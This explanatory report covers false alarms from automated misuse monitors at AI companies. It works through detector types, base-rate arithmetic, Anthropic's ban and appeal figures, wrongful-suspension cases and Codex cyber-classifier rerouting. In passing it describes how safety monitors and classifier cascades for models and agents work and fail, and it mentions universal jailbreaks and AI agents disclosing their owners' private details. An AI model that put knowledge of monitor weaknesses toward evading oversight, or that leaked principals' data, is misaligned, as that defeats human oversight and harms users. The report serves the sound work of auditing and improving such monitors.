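# Explaining false alarms from automated monitors of AI misuse and safety

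## How a monitor's flag becomes a penalty, and why false alarms are common

AI companies and online platforms use automated monitors to search their services for signs of misuse or danger, such as attempts to write malware, threats of violence, images of child abuse or a hijacked account. Some monitors check AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks by itself) as well as human users. A flag is a monitor's output marking a request, an account or an action as suspect. A flag on something that breaks no rule is a false positive, or false alarm.

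Operators automate monitoring because of its volume. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the detectors around the company's Claude models have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, which is more than any staff could review. People who are wrongly flagged may lose one answer from a chatbot or an account that holds years of mail and photographs, and in rare cases they may hear from the police. They often learn little about the cause. How much an operator could tell them depends on the kind of detector that raised the flag and on what they want to know.

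### From detection to penalty

Suppose someone asks a chatbot a question about computer security. A detector gives the message a score, and the operator flags the message if the score is above a set threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for Google's Gemini models. The detector is a probe, a small model that takes as input the numbers Gemini computes internally while processing a prompt. If the probe's score exceeds the threshold, the operator can step in before Gemini continues its answer.

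People choose that threshold, and in doing so they judge whose false alarms matter more. Kramár and colleagues picked the value that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt carried a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. They call it "acceptable" for the detector to flag harmless security questions occasionally. Wrongly flagging a security student therefore counts one twenty-fifth as much as wrongly flagging someone who asks about a recipe. An operator can explain and defend a weighting like this, even if nobody can say why one particular message scored high.

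The threshold can differ between users. Anthropic says in *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies, so the same sentence can be flagged for one user but not another. If earlier false alarms count as violations, each one also makes the next more likely.

A person may or may not review a flag. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that its team "may review" flagged content. OpenAI describes a firmer procedure for violence in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation alongside the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewer can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer study or find that it warrants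 a ban. In a report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI also describes an automated system that tracks each account's history of violations and sends the user warnings about possible termination.

Most penalties are mild. On ChatGPT, a flag typically leads to a warning or a blocked reply, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, which reserves bans for "egregious behavior". When a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can change Claude's reply by adding instructions to the standing text that guides it, and the user might never notice. Another mild measure is to send the flagged request to a less capable model than the one the user chose. At the severe end, OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

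There is often another threshold between a blocked reply and a closed account, and it applies to the account's whole record. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the OpenAI models sold through Microsoft's Azure cloud, the customer gets an email once a "threshold of abusive behavior" has been confirmed. Except in severe or recurring cases, the customer then typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to businesses that build on Claude are based on thresholds across their entire account. A software firm can therefore receive a warning because of several messages together rather than any single one, and its own customers may have written some of them.

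### Four kinds of detector

Hash matching is the simplest to explain. The operator computes a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file and flags the file if the fingerprint matches one on a list of known illegal files. If the flag is wrong, either the comparison failed or the entry should not have been on the list, and someone with access to the file and the list can check both. The method finds only files already on the list, so Anthropic runs a separate machine-learning classifier for new material. In the first half of 2026, hash matching led to 12,614 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child-abuse reports, and the classifier led to 2,018, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*.

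A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to give content a score or a label. The operator can tell the user which category the classifier covers and that the score exceeded the threshold, but the score alone does not show which phrase raised it.

When a language model acts as the judge, the operator gives it a written description of what to look for, followed by the user's text, and takes its reply as the verdict. Kramár and colleagues compare their probes against Gemini used in this way. Of the four detectors, only a judge can also write out a reason, called a rationale, which the operator could forward to the user. The rationale may not describe how the model actually reached its verdict. In practice, judges and trained classifiers overlap. Anthropic uses the term "classifiers" for Claude models that it has either prompted or fine-tuned for the task.

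Account-level signals, such as where the user connects from, how the user pays or a sudden jump in activity, concern the account rather than anything the user wrote. Some of the reasons given for these flags are clearer than others. "You opened this account from a country we do not serve" is short, factual and easy to contest. "Unusual activity", the phrase Anthropic uses for organisations it has put on hold, does not specify which normal pattern the activity departed from. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries to find conduct that appears to break the rules "only in aggregate". With either kind of flag, there may be no single offending message to show the user.

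Computer security had the same divide long before chatbots. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) contrasts signature detection, which looks for behaviour on a preset list of forbidden actions, with anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual for a given user as suspect. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks, which signature detection has trouble with, but its flags show little more than that the user's behaviour has changed.

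### How many flags are wrong

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a monitor flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The base rate is the share of all cases it checks that are real violations. When violations are rare, a monitor can have low precision even if its false-positive rate is low.

Take a service with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are abusive. The detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It produces 900 correct flags. It also flags 0.5% of 999,000 innocent accounts, which is 4,995. Precision is 900 divided by 5,895, or about 15%. As a general formula:

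precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The operator of this service could truthfully say that its detector clears 99.5% of innocent users, even though more than five in six of the users it flags are innocent. With the same detector, precision rises to about 65% if 1% of accounts are abusive and falls below 2% if 0.01% are.

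Axelsson worked through the same arithmetic for computer intrusions. He assumed a small installation that generates a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to real attacks. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Catching more of the attacks hardly raises that share, because it depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Axelsson also thought that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore true alarms if most were false, though his evidence came from power stations and paper mills, since nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

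The formula still applies when a language model does the flagging. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that check whether the citations in scientific papers are genuine, estimates how these tools would perform if 2% of citations were bad. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the checker, roughly 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer bad citations but would have more than twice the precision, because it raised far fewer false alarms.

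For monitors of AI agents, *StepShield* (2026) reports that about 60% of a language-model judge's alerts were right, compared with about 9% for a guard that works by matching patterns. The difference comes from their false-positive rates, which were 5.6% for the judge and 78% for the guard. But the test set had a base rate of 8.1%, which the paper treats as realistic, and a service whose users are nearly all honest would have a far lower one. If the judge's error rates stayed the same at the 0.1% base rate from the example above, the formula gives a figure of under 2% for the share of its alerts that would be right.

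The two standard remedies are a stricter threshold and a second check. The table applies both to the million accounts. Except in the first row, the error rates are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Setting | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Abusive accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 900 | 4,995 | 15% | 100 |
| Stricter threshold: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% | 300 |
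| Original threshold, then a check that confirms 95% of right flags and 10% of wrong ones | 855 | about 500 | 63% | 145 |
| The same, but the check confirms 50% of wrong flags | 855 | about 2,500 | 26% | 145 |

A stricter threshold raises precision but misses more abuse. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a language model flagged posts in which AI agents seemed to disclose private details about their owners. Human annotators checked 600 of the flags and found that 12.0% of the high-confidence flags were wrong, compared with 41.1% of the medium-confidence ones. The paper calls these figures false positive rates, but they are shares of flags, not of innocent posts, so in this report's terms they are one minus precision. Using the same label for both quantities is a common source of confusion when operators publish error figures, so it helps to check the denominator.

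A second check reduces false alarms while missing less abuse, provided that it does not repeat the errors of the first. The first detector can use little compute and flag many exchanges if its flags lead only to a closer examination. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Anthropic to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, the first classifier passed about 10% of traffic on to a stronger one. The later production design, tested on live traffic without blocking anything, flagged 0.05% of exchanges, whereas the earlier generation of the system had refused 0.38%. Per million exchanges, that is 500 flags compared with 3,800 refusals. These shares of all traffic limit how many people false alarms can affect, but calculating precision would require knowing how many of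 the 500 were real attempts.

The last row of the table shows what happens when the second check tends to make the same mistakes as the first. A second model that sees only the same message and has learned from similar examples may well misread the same words. Having a human reviewer read the whole conversation, or calling the account's owner, adds new evidence.

A second check can also leave users restricted when their cases are doubtful. *SIRF* (2026) describes a live risk-control system in which a second model re-examines users flagged by a first. The operator escalates cases that the second model confidently classifies as bad, releases those it confidently classifies as good, and keeps the rest under the original restriction. The released users were equivalent to about 20% of the first model's false positives, which is an improvement but suggests that most wrongly flagged users stayed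 restricted. The paper omits exact thresholds and absolute volumes "for compliance".

False alarms are more common for some kinds of harmless prompt than for others. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of cyber misuse. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary harmless prompts but 14.09% of harmless security prompts, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 6.71% of the security prompts, but it missed 16.01% of short attack prompts, compared with 8.58% for Flash. A service's overall false-positive rate can therefore be accurate but almost useless to a security researcher who wants to know how likely she is to be wrongly flagged.

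### Four answers to "why was I flagged?"

When a user asks why, there are at least four possible answers, and operators often don't give the one the user wanted.

The simplest reply names the rule, such as "this broke our policy on cyber abuse". Every operator can give this reply, since the operator had to apply some rule to act. The reply may still be vague. The grounds that OpenAI lists for account warnings include specific ones, such as sexual content involving minors, and vague ones, such as "abnormal usage that raises compliance concerns".

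A more useful reply for most users identifies the message, file or login that triggered the flag. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer whose work included exports, backups and migrations asks to be told "which conversation or request triggered the warning". The developer argues that without this information, a user cannot sensibly change anything. The post is one person's account, and it does not establish that the flag was wrong. Still, an operator can meet the request without disclosing how the detector works, at least where a particular message was the trigger. Some detectors make it easy to narrow the search further. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, for example, takes its score from the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, so an operator could in principle point to that stretch.

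Explaining how the detector got from that content to that score is a further step, which requires identifying which features of the text counted and how heavily. This is trivial for a hash match, but for a trained classifier, neither the user nor the operator may be able to do it. Such an explanation can help an internal reviewer who has to confirm or reverse a flag, because it shows what to check, but the reviewer mostly needs to see the content in context and know roughly how reliable flags of this type are.

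The last reply explains why the system flagged something innocent, so it makes sense only after the operator has accepted that the flag was wrong. Sometimes the cause is a bug, which engineers can find, fix and disclose. *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) reports that a software fault at the chat platform Discord may have led to around 8,200 erroneous bans. Far more often, nothing has broken. The 4,995 wrong flags in the worked example come from a detector that performs exactly as its makers measured, and the operator should tell each person affected that the chosen threshold produces a certain number of mistakes and that their flag was one of them.

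Different people want different answers from this list. The user wants to know which rule was applied and to what content, so they can contest the decision or avoid a repeat. A regulator is less interested in one message than in how the detector reaches its scores, how often it errs and whether the errors fall on particular groups. The public mostly wants to know why an error happened and whether it could happen to them. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google wrongly suspended a developer's account in November 2026 while he was trying to use Antigravity, the company's AI coding tool, and that other developers then began to ask whether it was safe to use Gemini on their main Google account. Seeing the notice Google sent him would not have answered their question.

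### Explaining the error, justifying the decision

All four replies explain something, but none justifies the penalty. To justify it, the operator has to show that acting on the flag was reasonable given what it knew at the time. That depends on how often flags with such a score are right, how much harm would follow if this one were right, how badly the penalty would hurt an innocent person, how easily the operator could undo it, and whether the operator could have checked further with little effort. A careful ban may have been reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong, and catching a real abuser doesn't make a hasty ban reasonable.

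Whether 15% precision justifies a penalty depends on how severe the penalty is. Holding back a single reply from 5,895 people, or asking them to confirm who they are, may be justified to stop 900 abusers. Permanently closing 4,995 innocent accounts is much harder to defend on the same evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that when hackers are rare, even a good system's alarm may not make it more likely than not that the user is a hacker, so acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring every alarm makes the system useless. The paper proposes what it calls waiting-time policies for responding to alarms.

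Explaining a penalty is different from justifying it, and an operator may be able to do only one. Discord's bug explains the wrongful bans, but it does not show that it was reasonable to run a system in which such bans could accumulate from May onwards. Another operator might know from careful audits that 95 of every 100 flags above a certain score are correct, but have no idea what in a given message produced the score. It would then have a general reason to act on the flag but no explanation to give the person concerned.

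Google's handling of the November case included some of each. The developer, Noah Dunnagan, first saw a message saying that his account broke the company's rules and that a bot might have set it up, according to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. That gave him a rule and a suspicion, and the suspicion was false. Two days later Google published a longer statement, which NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?* reproduces. It called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and attributed it to automated systems that search for "anomalous signals of potential account hijacking or abuse". The statement identified the kind of detector but not the signal, so Dunnagan still could not tell what he had done to set it off, and neither could anyone who wanted to avoid a similar suspension.

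In the rest of the statement, Google defended its checks by comparing them to a bank's fraud monitoring, pointing out that suspensions protect people whose accounts have been hijacked, and promising that more users would be able to restore their accounts by text message. The comparison has some force, because a hijacker can do a lot of damage in the hours a slower review would take, and a quick way to restore an account reduces the harm from each mistake. But Google also relied on the claim that "false positives are rare" without specifying the group in which they are rare. In the worked example, false alarms affect one innocent account in 200 and still make up 85% of all flags. Judging whether such a flag was reasonable grounds for locking someone out of his mail requires the share of suspended accounts that were false positives, which Google did not give.

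## Account suspensions and appeals at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic publishes more about its bans than Google gave in its statement. Every six months it reports how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it reversed on appeal ("appeal overturns"). Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These reports don't give an error rate, because overturns include only the appeals that succeeded. The number of wrongful bans could be far larger than the number of overturns, or even somewhat smaller.

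### Anthropic's bans, appeals and overturns

Dividing the overturns by the appeals and by the bans gives the last two columns of the table.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
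| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Until the end of 2025, Anthropic reversed three or four bans for every hundred appeals. In the first half of 2026, it reversed more than ten. Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold from the previous half-year, while reversals rose about 25-fold. At the late-2025 rate, the 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 reversals, about 29,000 fewer than Anthropic made. Anthropic did not explain the change alongside the figures.

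Several causes could explain these numbers. A new detector or a lower threshold may have caught more innocent people. Appeals staff may have become more careful or more forgiving. Anthropic may have found one large mistake and corrected it in bulk. A backlog of old appeals explains little. The company received only about 123,000 appeals in the three earlier half-years combined, and nearly a quarter of those would have had to succeed late to account for the extra 29,000.

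The mix of bans may also have changed. In its report on the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) described action against users who had violated its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. In its report on the second half, Anthropic (2026) added violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The company may only have been describing the same bans more fully, but if it began to count other kinds, the rows of the table do not measure quite the same thing.

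The 11.4 million figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives no breakdown by reason. A person who opens an account from a country that Anthropic does not serve has broken a rule but may not have misused the model. Without a breakdown, readers cannot tell whether the increase came from detectors of dangerous requests, location checks or a wave of fake registrations. Anthropic's separate *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) does not fill the gap, since it covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act, and only from May to December 2025.

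### Why overturns do not count the false alarms

The 42,000 overturned bans are a minimum for the number of wrongful bans only if every reversal corrected an error, and some may not have. A reviewer might give a second chance to someone who did break a rule. Or a thief might have used a stolen account to write spam. In that case the account's owner was wrongly banned and should get the account back, but the flag was not a false positive because the messages were spam.

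The figure also leaves out any mistakes that the company corrected without an appeal, and any appeals that it wrongly refused. Appeals still waiting for a decision lower the rate too. Anthropic does not report how many were pending, but if a quarter of the 398,000 were undecided when it compiled the figures, it would have reversed about 14% of those it had decided.

Applying the reversal rate to every ban gives a much larger estimate. If 10.6% of all 11.4 million bans were wrong, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. This calculation assumes that users who never appealed were wrongly banned as often as users who did, but there are reasons to think their rate was higher and reasons to think it was lower.

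Someone who registers a thousand fake accounts to send spam has little reason to write a thousand appeals, so the accounts without an appeal probably include most of the plainly abusive ones. But plenty of innocent people don't appeal. They may have lost a free account they hardly used, missed the email, or assumed nobody would answer. The estimate depends heavily on how many of these people there are. If each appeal concerned a different account, about 11 million banned accounts were never appealed. In the next table, only the share of errors among those 11 million varies, on the assumption that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly.

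| Assumed share of unappealed bans that were wrong | Wrongful bans in total |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 53,000 |
| 1% | about 152,000 |
| 5% | about 592,000 |
| 10.6% | about 1.2 million |

All four totals fit the published figures equally well. Collecting more appeals would not help much to narrow them down, because people choose whether to appeal and the published figures don't cover those who chose not to.

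Anthropic could estimate how many of its bans were wrong by auditing a random sample of 2,000, whether or not the users had appealed. Reviewers who took no part in the original decisions would examine the full records. If they judged 2% of the bans to be wrong, the true share would probably be between 1.4% and 2.6%, or about 160,000 to 300,000 accounts. That range is still wide, but it is much narrower than the one in the table. Reviewing 2,000 cases would be a small task for a company that received 398,000 appeals in the same period.

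If most banned accounts belong to spammers, a simple random sample would contain few long-standing or paying customers, who have the most to lose. If these customers made up 1% of bans, only about 20 would appear among the 2,000, too few to estimate how often their bans are mistaken. Anthropic would have to sample them separately. It would also need a separate sample for each ground for banning, because mistaking a user's location and misreading a conversation are different errors with different remedies.

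Even a good audit would measure only the precision of the bans, meaning the share that were correct. Calculating the false-positive rate also requires the number of innocent accounts the monitors checked, and the company does not publish its number of accounts alongside its number of bans. Simpler figures would still be useful, such as a count of overturned bans by reason, which would show whether the rise in early 2026 came from one faulty detector or from all of them.

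### A company locked out for 15 hours

On 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine company whose app handles international transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards. Belo's staff lost their conversation histories and the connections they had built between Claude and other software. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the lockout lasted 15 hours.

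The notice Belo received shows how little a user may learn. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic wrote that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated the Usage Policy, that staff had reviewed the signals to validate the finding, and that it had therefore revoked access. The notice linked to an appeal form.

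The only rule Anthropic named was the Usage Policy, which is its entire rule book for Claude, so Belo could not tell whether the accusation concerned malware, fraud or something else. The word "signals" is just as vague, since it could refer to what employees typed, where they logged in or how the company paid. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, wrote on X that he had no idea which policy the company had broken.

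Anthropic restored the accounts after Molina's complaint spread widely. According to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*, Anthropic emailed Belo to say it had investigated the appeal and to apologise for the inconvenience. "Apparently it was a false positive," Molina wrote, but neither report includes an explanation from Anthropic of what went wrong.

The reversal is good evidence that Anthropic no longer thought the ban justified, but weaker evidence that the monitor raised a false alarm. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article pointed out that one employee might have asked Claude something that broke the rules. If so, the flag was correct, and the mistake was to punish everyone else at the company for it. Belo would want to know which happened, because it could talk to an employee but could do nothing about a faulty detector.

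The claim that staff had validated the signals makes the case harder to understand. If they did, they either made the same mistake as the detector or had less information than the person who handled the appeal. A reviewer who sees a list of alerts can confirm that the system raised them without learning what the company does or who wrote the messages. Belo could not tell from the notice how thorough the review had been, and being told that a person had checked may have made the accusation seem better founded than it was.

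Tom's Hardware could not tell whether Anthropic restored the accounts so quickly because of the bad publicity or would have done so anyway. The outlet also mentions users who claimed to have waited months for an answer to the same form, though nobody has verified those claims. Anthropic does not explain whether restoring the accounts of a company like Belo adds one overturn to its statistics or more than 60.

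An unverified forum post by alpinisme, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, describes another company-wide ban. About 70 people at the agricultural technology company where alpinisme worked woke up to suspension emails. Each email linked to a personal appeal, so alpinisme first assumed the ban was individual and searched recent activity for the cause, then learned from colleagues that everyone had lost access. If the post is accurate, Anthropic failed to tell users whom the ban covered, which it could have done without revealing how it detects misuse.

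### What the help pages add

General help pages cannot explain an individual ban, but they describe what the operator expects users to do about one. Anthropic lists three possible grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, opening an account from an unsupported location and violations of the terms of service. To appeal, users must log in with the banned account and fill out a form. Users whose organisation is on hold can see this on the login screen and click "Request a review", which would have cleared up some of the forum poster's confusion.

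Most banned users can also export their data. This lets them keep their files, and rereading old conversations gives them some chance of guessing which one led to the ban, which helps with an appeal. Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation, which is sensible when the account holds illegal images or instructions for a weapon. But a user wrongly flagged by a monitor for something very serious may then have less material to support an appeal.

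Anthropic sets no deadline for answering appeals. It warns that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and more email, but does not say how long they normally take. It also does not state what standard staff use to decide appeals, or promise to tell users why an appeal failed.

OpenAI distinguishes more clearly between kinds of restriction: temporary safety suspensions, permanent closures, and locks on accounts that a stranger may have entered or whose owner has not completed an age check. The distinctions are useful because the remedies differ. Changing a password helps if someone has stolen the account, but it will not reverse a closure for fraud. OpenAI also addresses a common fear by telling users that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure.

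OpenAI refers users to the notice they received to find the specific reason for a suspension. It asks them to explain in their appeal what they were doing with the account and why they believe the decision was a mistake, and to add the dates of any suspected unauthorised access. A user can do this well only if the notice identified the activity that led to the suspension. For example, a programmer might defend some odd test prompts when the actual cause was a stolen access key that someone else used to send spam. The appeal would be honest but would not address the spam, and a reviewer might reject it without the programmer ever learning about the theft.

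The arrangement also depends on users receiving the notice. On 7 November 2026, users complained that OpenAI had closed free developer accounts, shared team accounts and $200-a-month subscriptions. Most of them said they had received no email and had learned of the closure from a login screen showing the account as deleted or deactivated, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026).

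These claims are unverified and do not establish that the closures were mistaken. At least one is doubtful, because the user described losing a Pro account after five years, when ChatGPT was not yet four years old. Still, OpenAI's help page allows for a missing email notice and directs those users to support staff, who would then have to give the reason the notice should have contained. The Digital Services Act sets legal requirements for such notices in the EU, but neither company's help page commits it to identifying the message or event behind a ban.

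### How OpenAI and Google explained their mistakes in public

In each case in the next table, the operator publicly admitted an error. OpenAI did so twice on its status page, where it normally reports outages. Google responded to the complaints about Noah Dunnagan's account with a longer statement on 30 November 2026.

| | OpenAI: suspended accounts | OpenAI: cancelled subscriptions | Google: Dunnagan's account |
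|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Accounts "incorrectly suspended" | Subscriptions "incorrectly cancelled" | A "false positive" |
| Cause given | "An issue" | None | Automated signals of hijacking or abuse, not further specified |
| Number affected | "Some" accounts | "A small number" of users | This account; such errors are "rare" |
| Changes promised | None | None | Fewer false positives, and more use of text-message verification |

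In its notice on the suspensions, OpenAI first reported a problem with account access, then acknowledged that it had suspended some accounts by mistake. It restored access and then continued to fix the effects on subscriptions and credits. It did not say whether a safety monitor had wrongly flagged the users or other software had failed.

The cause of a wrongful suspension matters to the user because OpenAI keeps a history of violations for each account. A billing fault may leave nothing on that record to remove, but if a monitor caused the suspension, an uncorrected entry could make the next penalty harsher. The notice contains no information on whether the suspension still counts against the user.

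The other notice, OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026), dates from 25 June, and OpenAI declared the matter resolved about ten hours later. The title is ambiguous, but it presumably means that OpenAI had cancelled the subscriptions by mistake. The notice doesn't connect the error to misuse detection, so it would be wrong to count it as a false alarm without more evidence. It does show that people can lose access to a paid service because of an error unrelated to anything they did, and that from the outside such an error looks much like a false alarm.

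A status page suits an outage, when everyone wants to know whether the service works again, but it leaves out most of what a wrongly suspended user would ask. Both notices say that all affected services have recovered, which treats the suspension as an interruption rather than an accusation that should be withdrawn.

Google explained more, partly because millions of people were watching. According to Infobae's *Google resuelve el bloqueo erróneo de cuentas de Gmail* (2026), Dunnagan tried on 28 November to reactivate an idle secondary account to redeem a free trial he had received as a gift. Google locked the account and sent a notice citing signs of automation or a possible breach of its rules on holding several accounts. He could appeal and download his data, and Google would not delete the account until October 2027.

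Employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, saw his complaint and helped him regain access to the account less than 17 hours after he posted. By 30 November the post had more than 4.6 million views. An ordinary user without contacts at Google would have had only the appeal form. Users quoted by TechRadar complain that Google's appeals are largely automated and unclear, but these claims are also unverified.

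Dunnagan guessed that activating a gift on the dormant account had triggered the lock, probably because it looked like fraud, according to ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026). This is plausible, since criminals do revive old accounts to exploit free trials, but he had no access to Google's records. Infobae presents much the same sequence as fact.

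Google did rule out one cause when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed that the use of Antigravity had not led to the lock. This was the most useful part of the explanation for developers who feared losing their email over an AI experiment, and it told attackers almost nothing they could use. Operators could more often tell users that a ban has nothing to do with their payments, or with anything they wrote. This leaves fewer possible causes without revealing how the detector works.

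Google also promised that its standard approach when someone breaks the rules for Gemini or Antigravity is to warn them and then disable only that service. But NDTV Profit notes that Google's broader generative AI policy allows it, in some circumstances, to restrict a user's whole Google account after repeated violations. A developer whom a monitor wrongly flags several times could therefore still face account-wide restrictions.

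AI tools did play a part in a separate group of suspensions. According to Infobae, these involved outside programs that accessed Google's models through the login permissions of Antigravity or Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for Gemini. Google announced that it would restore the accounts automatically and ask users to certify again that they would follow the rules. Anyone who broke the rules again could be permanently banned.

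A user named vrbarros wrote in the forum thread *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist* that he believed he had been suspended by mistake. He suspected that running several chat sessions at once had made him look like a bot, and insisted that his only outside tool was a browser extension for tracking his usage limits. No one has verified this. A reply mentioned a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts" and asked when he had received his notice, but did not address his theory.

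Restoring accounts in bulk like this is quick and spares innocent users from having to prove anything, but it also restores rule-breakers' accounts, without requiring anyone to work out which users were innocent. So neither the number of restored accounts nor any one user's restoration shows how many of the original flags were wrong.

Google's main remedy for ordinary lockouts is verification by text message, which it planned to extend from 1 December 2026. Pichai said that people could resolve such problems "in seconds, without waiting on us". Verification helps a user even if Google doesn't explain the lockout, because a code sent to a phone adds evidence that the first detector did not have. It works less well for someone whose account is tied to a number they no longer use, which is likely with a dormant account like Dunnagan's.

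Verification by text message can resolve only some accusations. Entering a code shows that the user controls a certain phone, which largely resolves a suspected hijacking. It would not have helped Belo if Anthropic was objecting to what the employees had asked Claude to do.

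## Cyber-misuse classifiers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Belo never learned whether its employees' prompts had led to the ban. In computer security, prompts often do lead to bans, and they are hard to judge because a defender looking for a weakness in her own company's login page may type the same sentence as a criminal looking for a way in.

### Why ordinary code can look like an attack

According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guidance page for the company's programming agent Codex, defenders depend on techniques that attackers can also use, including penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), large-scale scanning and malware analysis. The owner's permission usually makes such work legitimate, but it is in a contract or an email that the classifier never receives. A user can mention the permission in the prompt, but a criminal could also claim to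 have it.

Requests outside security work can also be ambiguous. In a report on malicious uses of its models, OpenAI (2025) described a "gray zone" of requests that may be harmless or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website.

On GitHub, where OpenAI maintains the Codex code, developers have filed dozens of complaints about false alarms. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) sorts them by the kind of work involved. They concern code for logins, cookies and network protocols, programs that read binary files, and tests of a product's own security. One developer was speeding up a machine-learning model for a competition. Another was reorganising a user interface and said that none of the prompts were related to security.

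Vaughan, an outsider, guesses at a reason for each kind, for example that login code resembles password theft. In the reply that Vaughan quotes, staff thanked the user for helping to "tune our classifier" but gave no cause. The complaints come only from people who felt wronged, and nobody outside OpenAI can check what they typed.

Experts sometimes disagree about whether a flag is wrong. Zvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* quotes the system card, a safety document OpenAI published with that model, which acknowledges that "experts may disagree on labels in edge cases". A classifier trained on those labels learns one side of each disagreement. A user on the other side will call the resulting flag a false alarm, while the operator may consider it a correct application of a strict rule. To explain the flag to that user, the operator has to state which requests the rule covers.

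Zvi is more concerned about whether the expert labels overlook dangerous requests. OpenAI had some reason to share this concern, since a competition it held found six complete and 14 partial "universal jailbreaks", reusable tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Widening the classifier's definition of misuse might catch more attackers, but it would also flag more people writing login code.

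### How users discovered the rerouting

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level could, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI took precautions because it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. Fortune (2026) reported that paying users could write, debug and test software with the model, while OpenAI reserved high-risk security uses for vetted professionals.

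According to Zvi's summary of the system card, the monitoring had two levels. The first detected requests about cybersecurity, and the second assessed whether they were safe to answer. OpenAI also tracked a risk level for each account. When the monitors classed traffic as high-risk, the system sent it to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills.

In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, a Codex Pro subscriber describes noticing the switch on 12 February. Codex became much slower in the afternoon and began to feel different. The subscriber then turned on logging and found GPT-5.2 named as the model in the record of a response. The switch would have been hard to identify without the log. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, another user found the new model about three times slower than the old one and wondered whether it was just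 a launch-day problem.

A third user in the same thread quoted OpenAI as saying that it planned to add notices to all versions of Codex, telling people about the rerouting and linking to an identity check. OpenAI had therefore begun rerouting people before all versions displayed a notice. *Cyber Safety* describes the next stage, in which a test version of the command-line tool displayed a message, the other versions were to follow within days, and users could report a mistaken reroute with `/feedback`.

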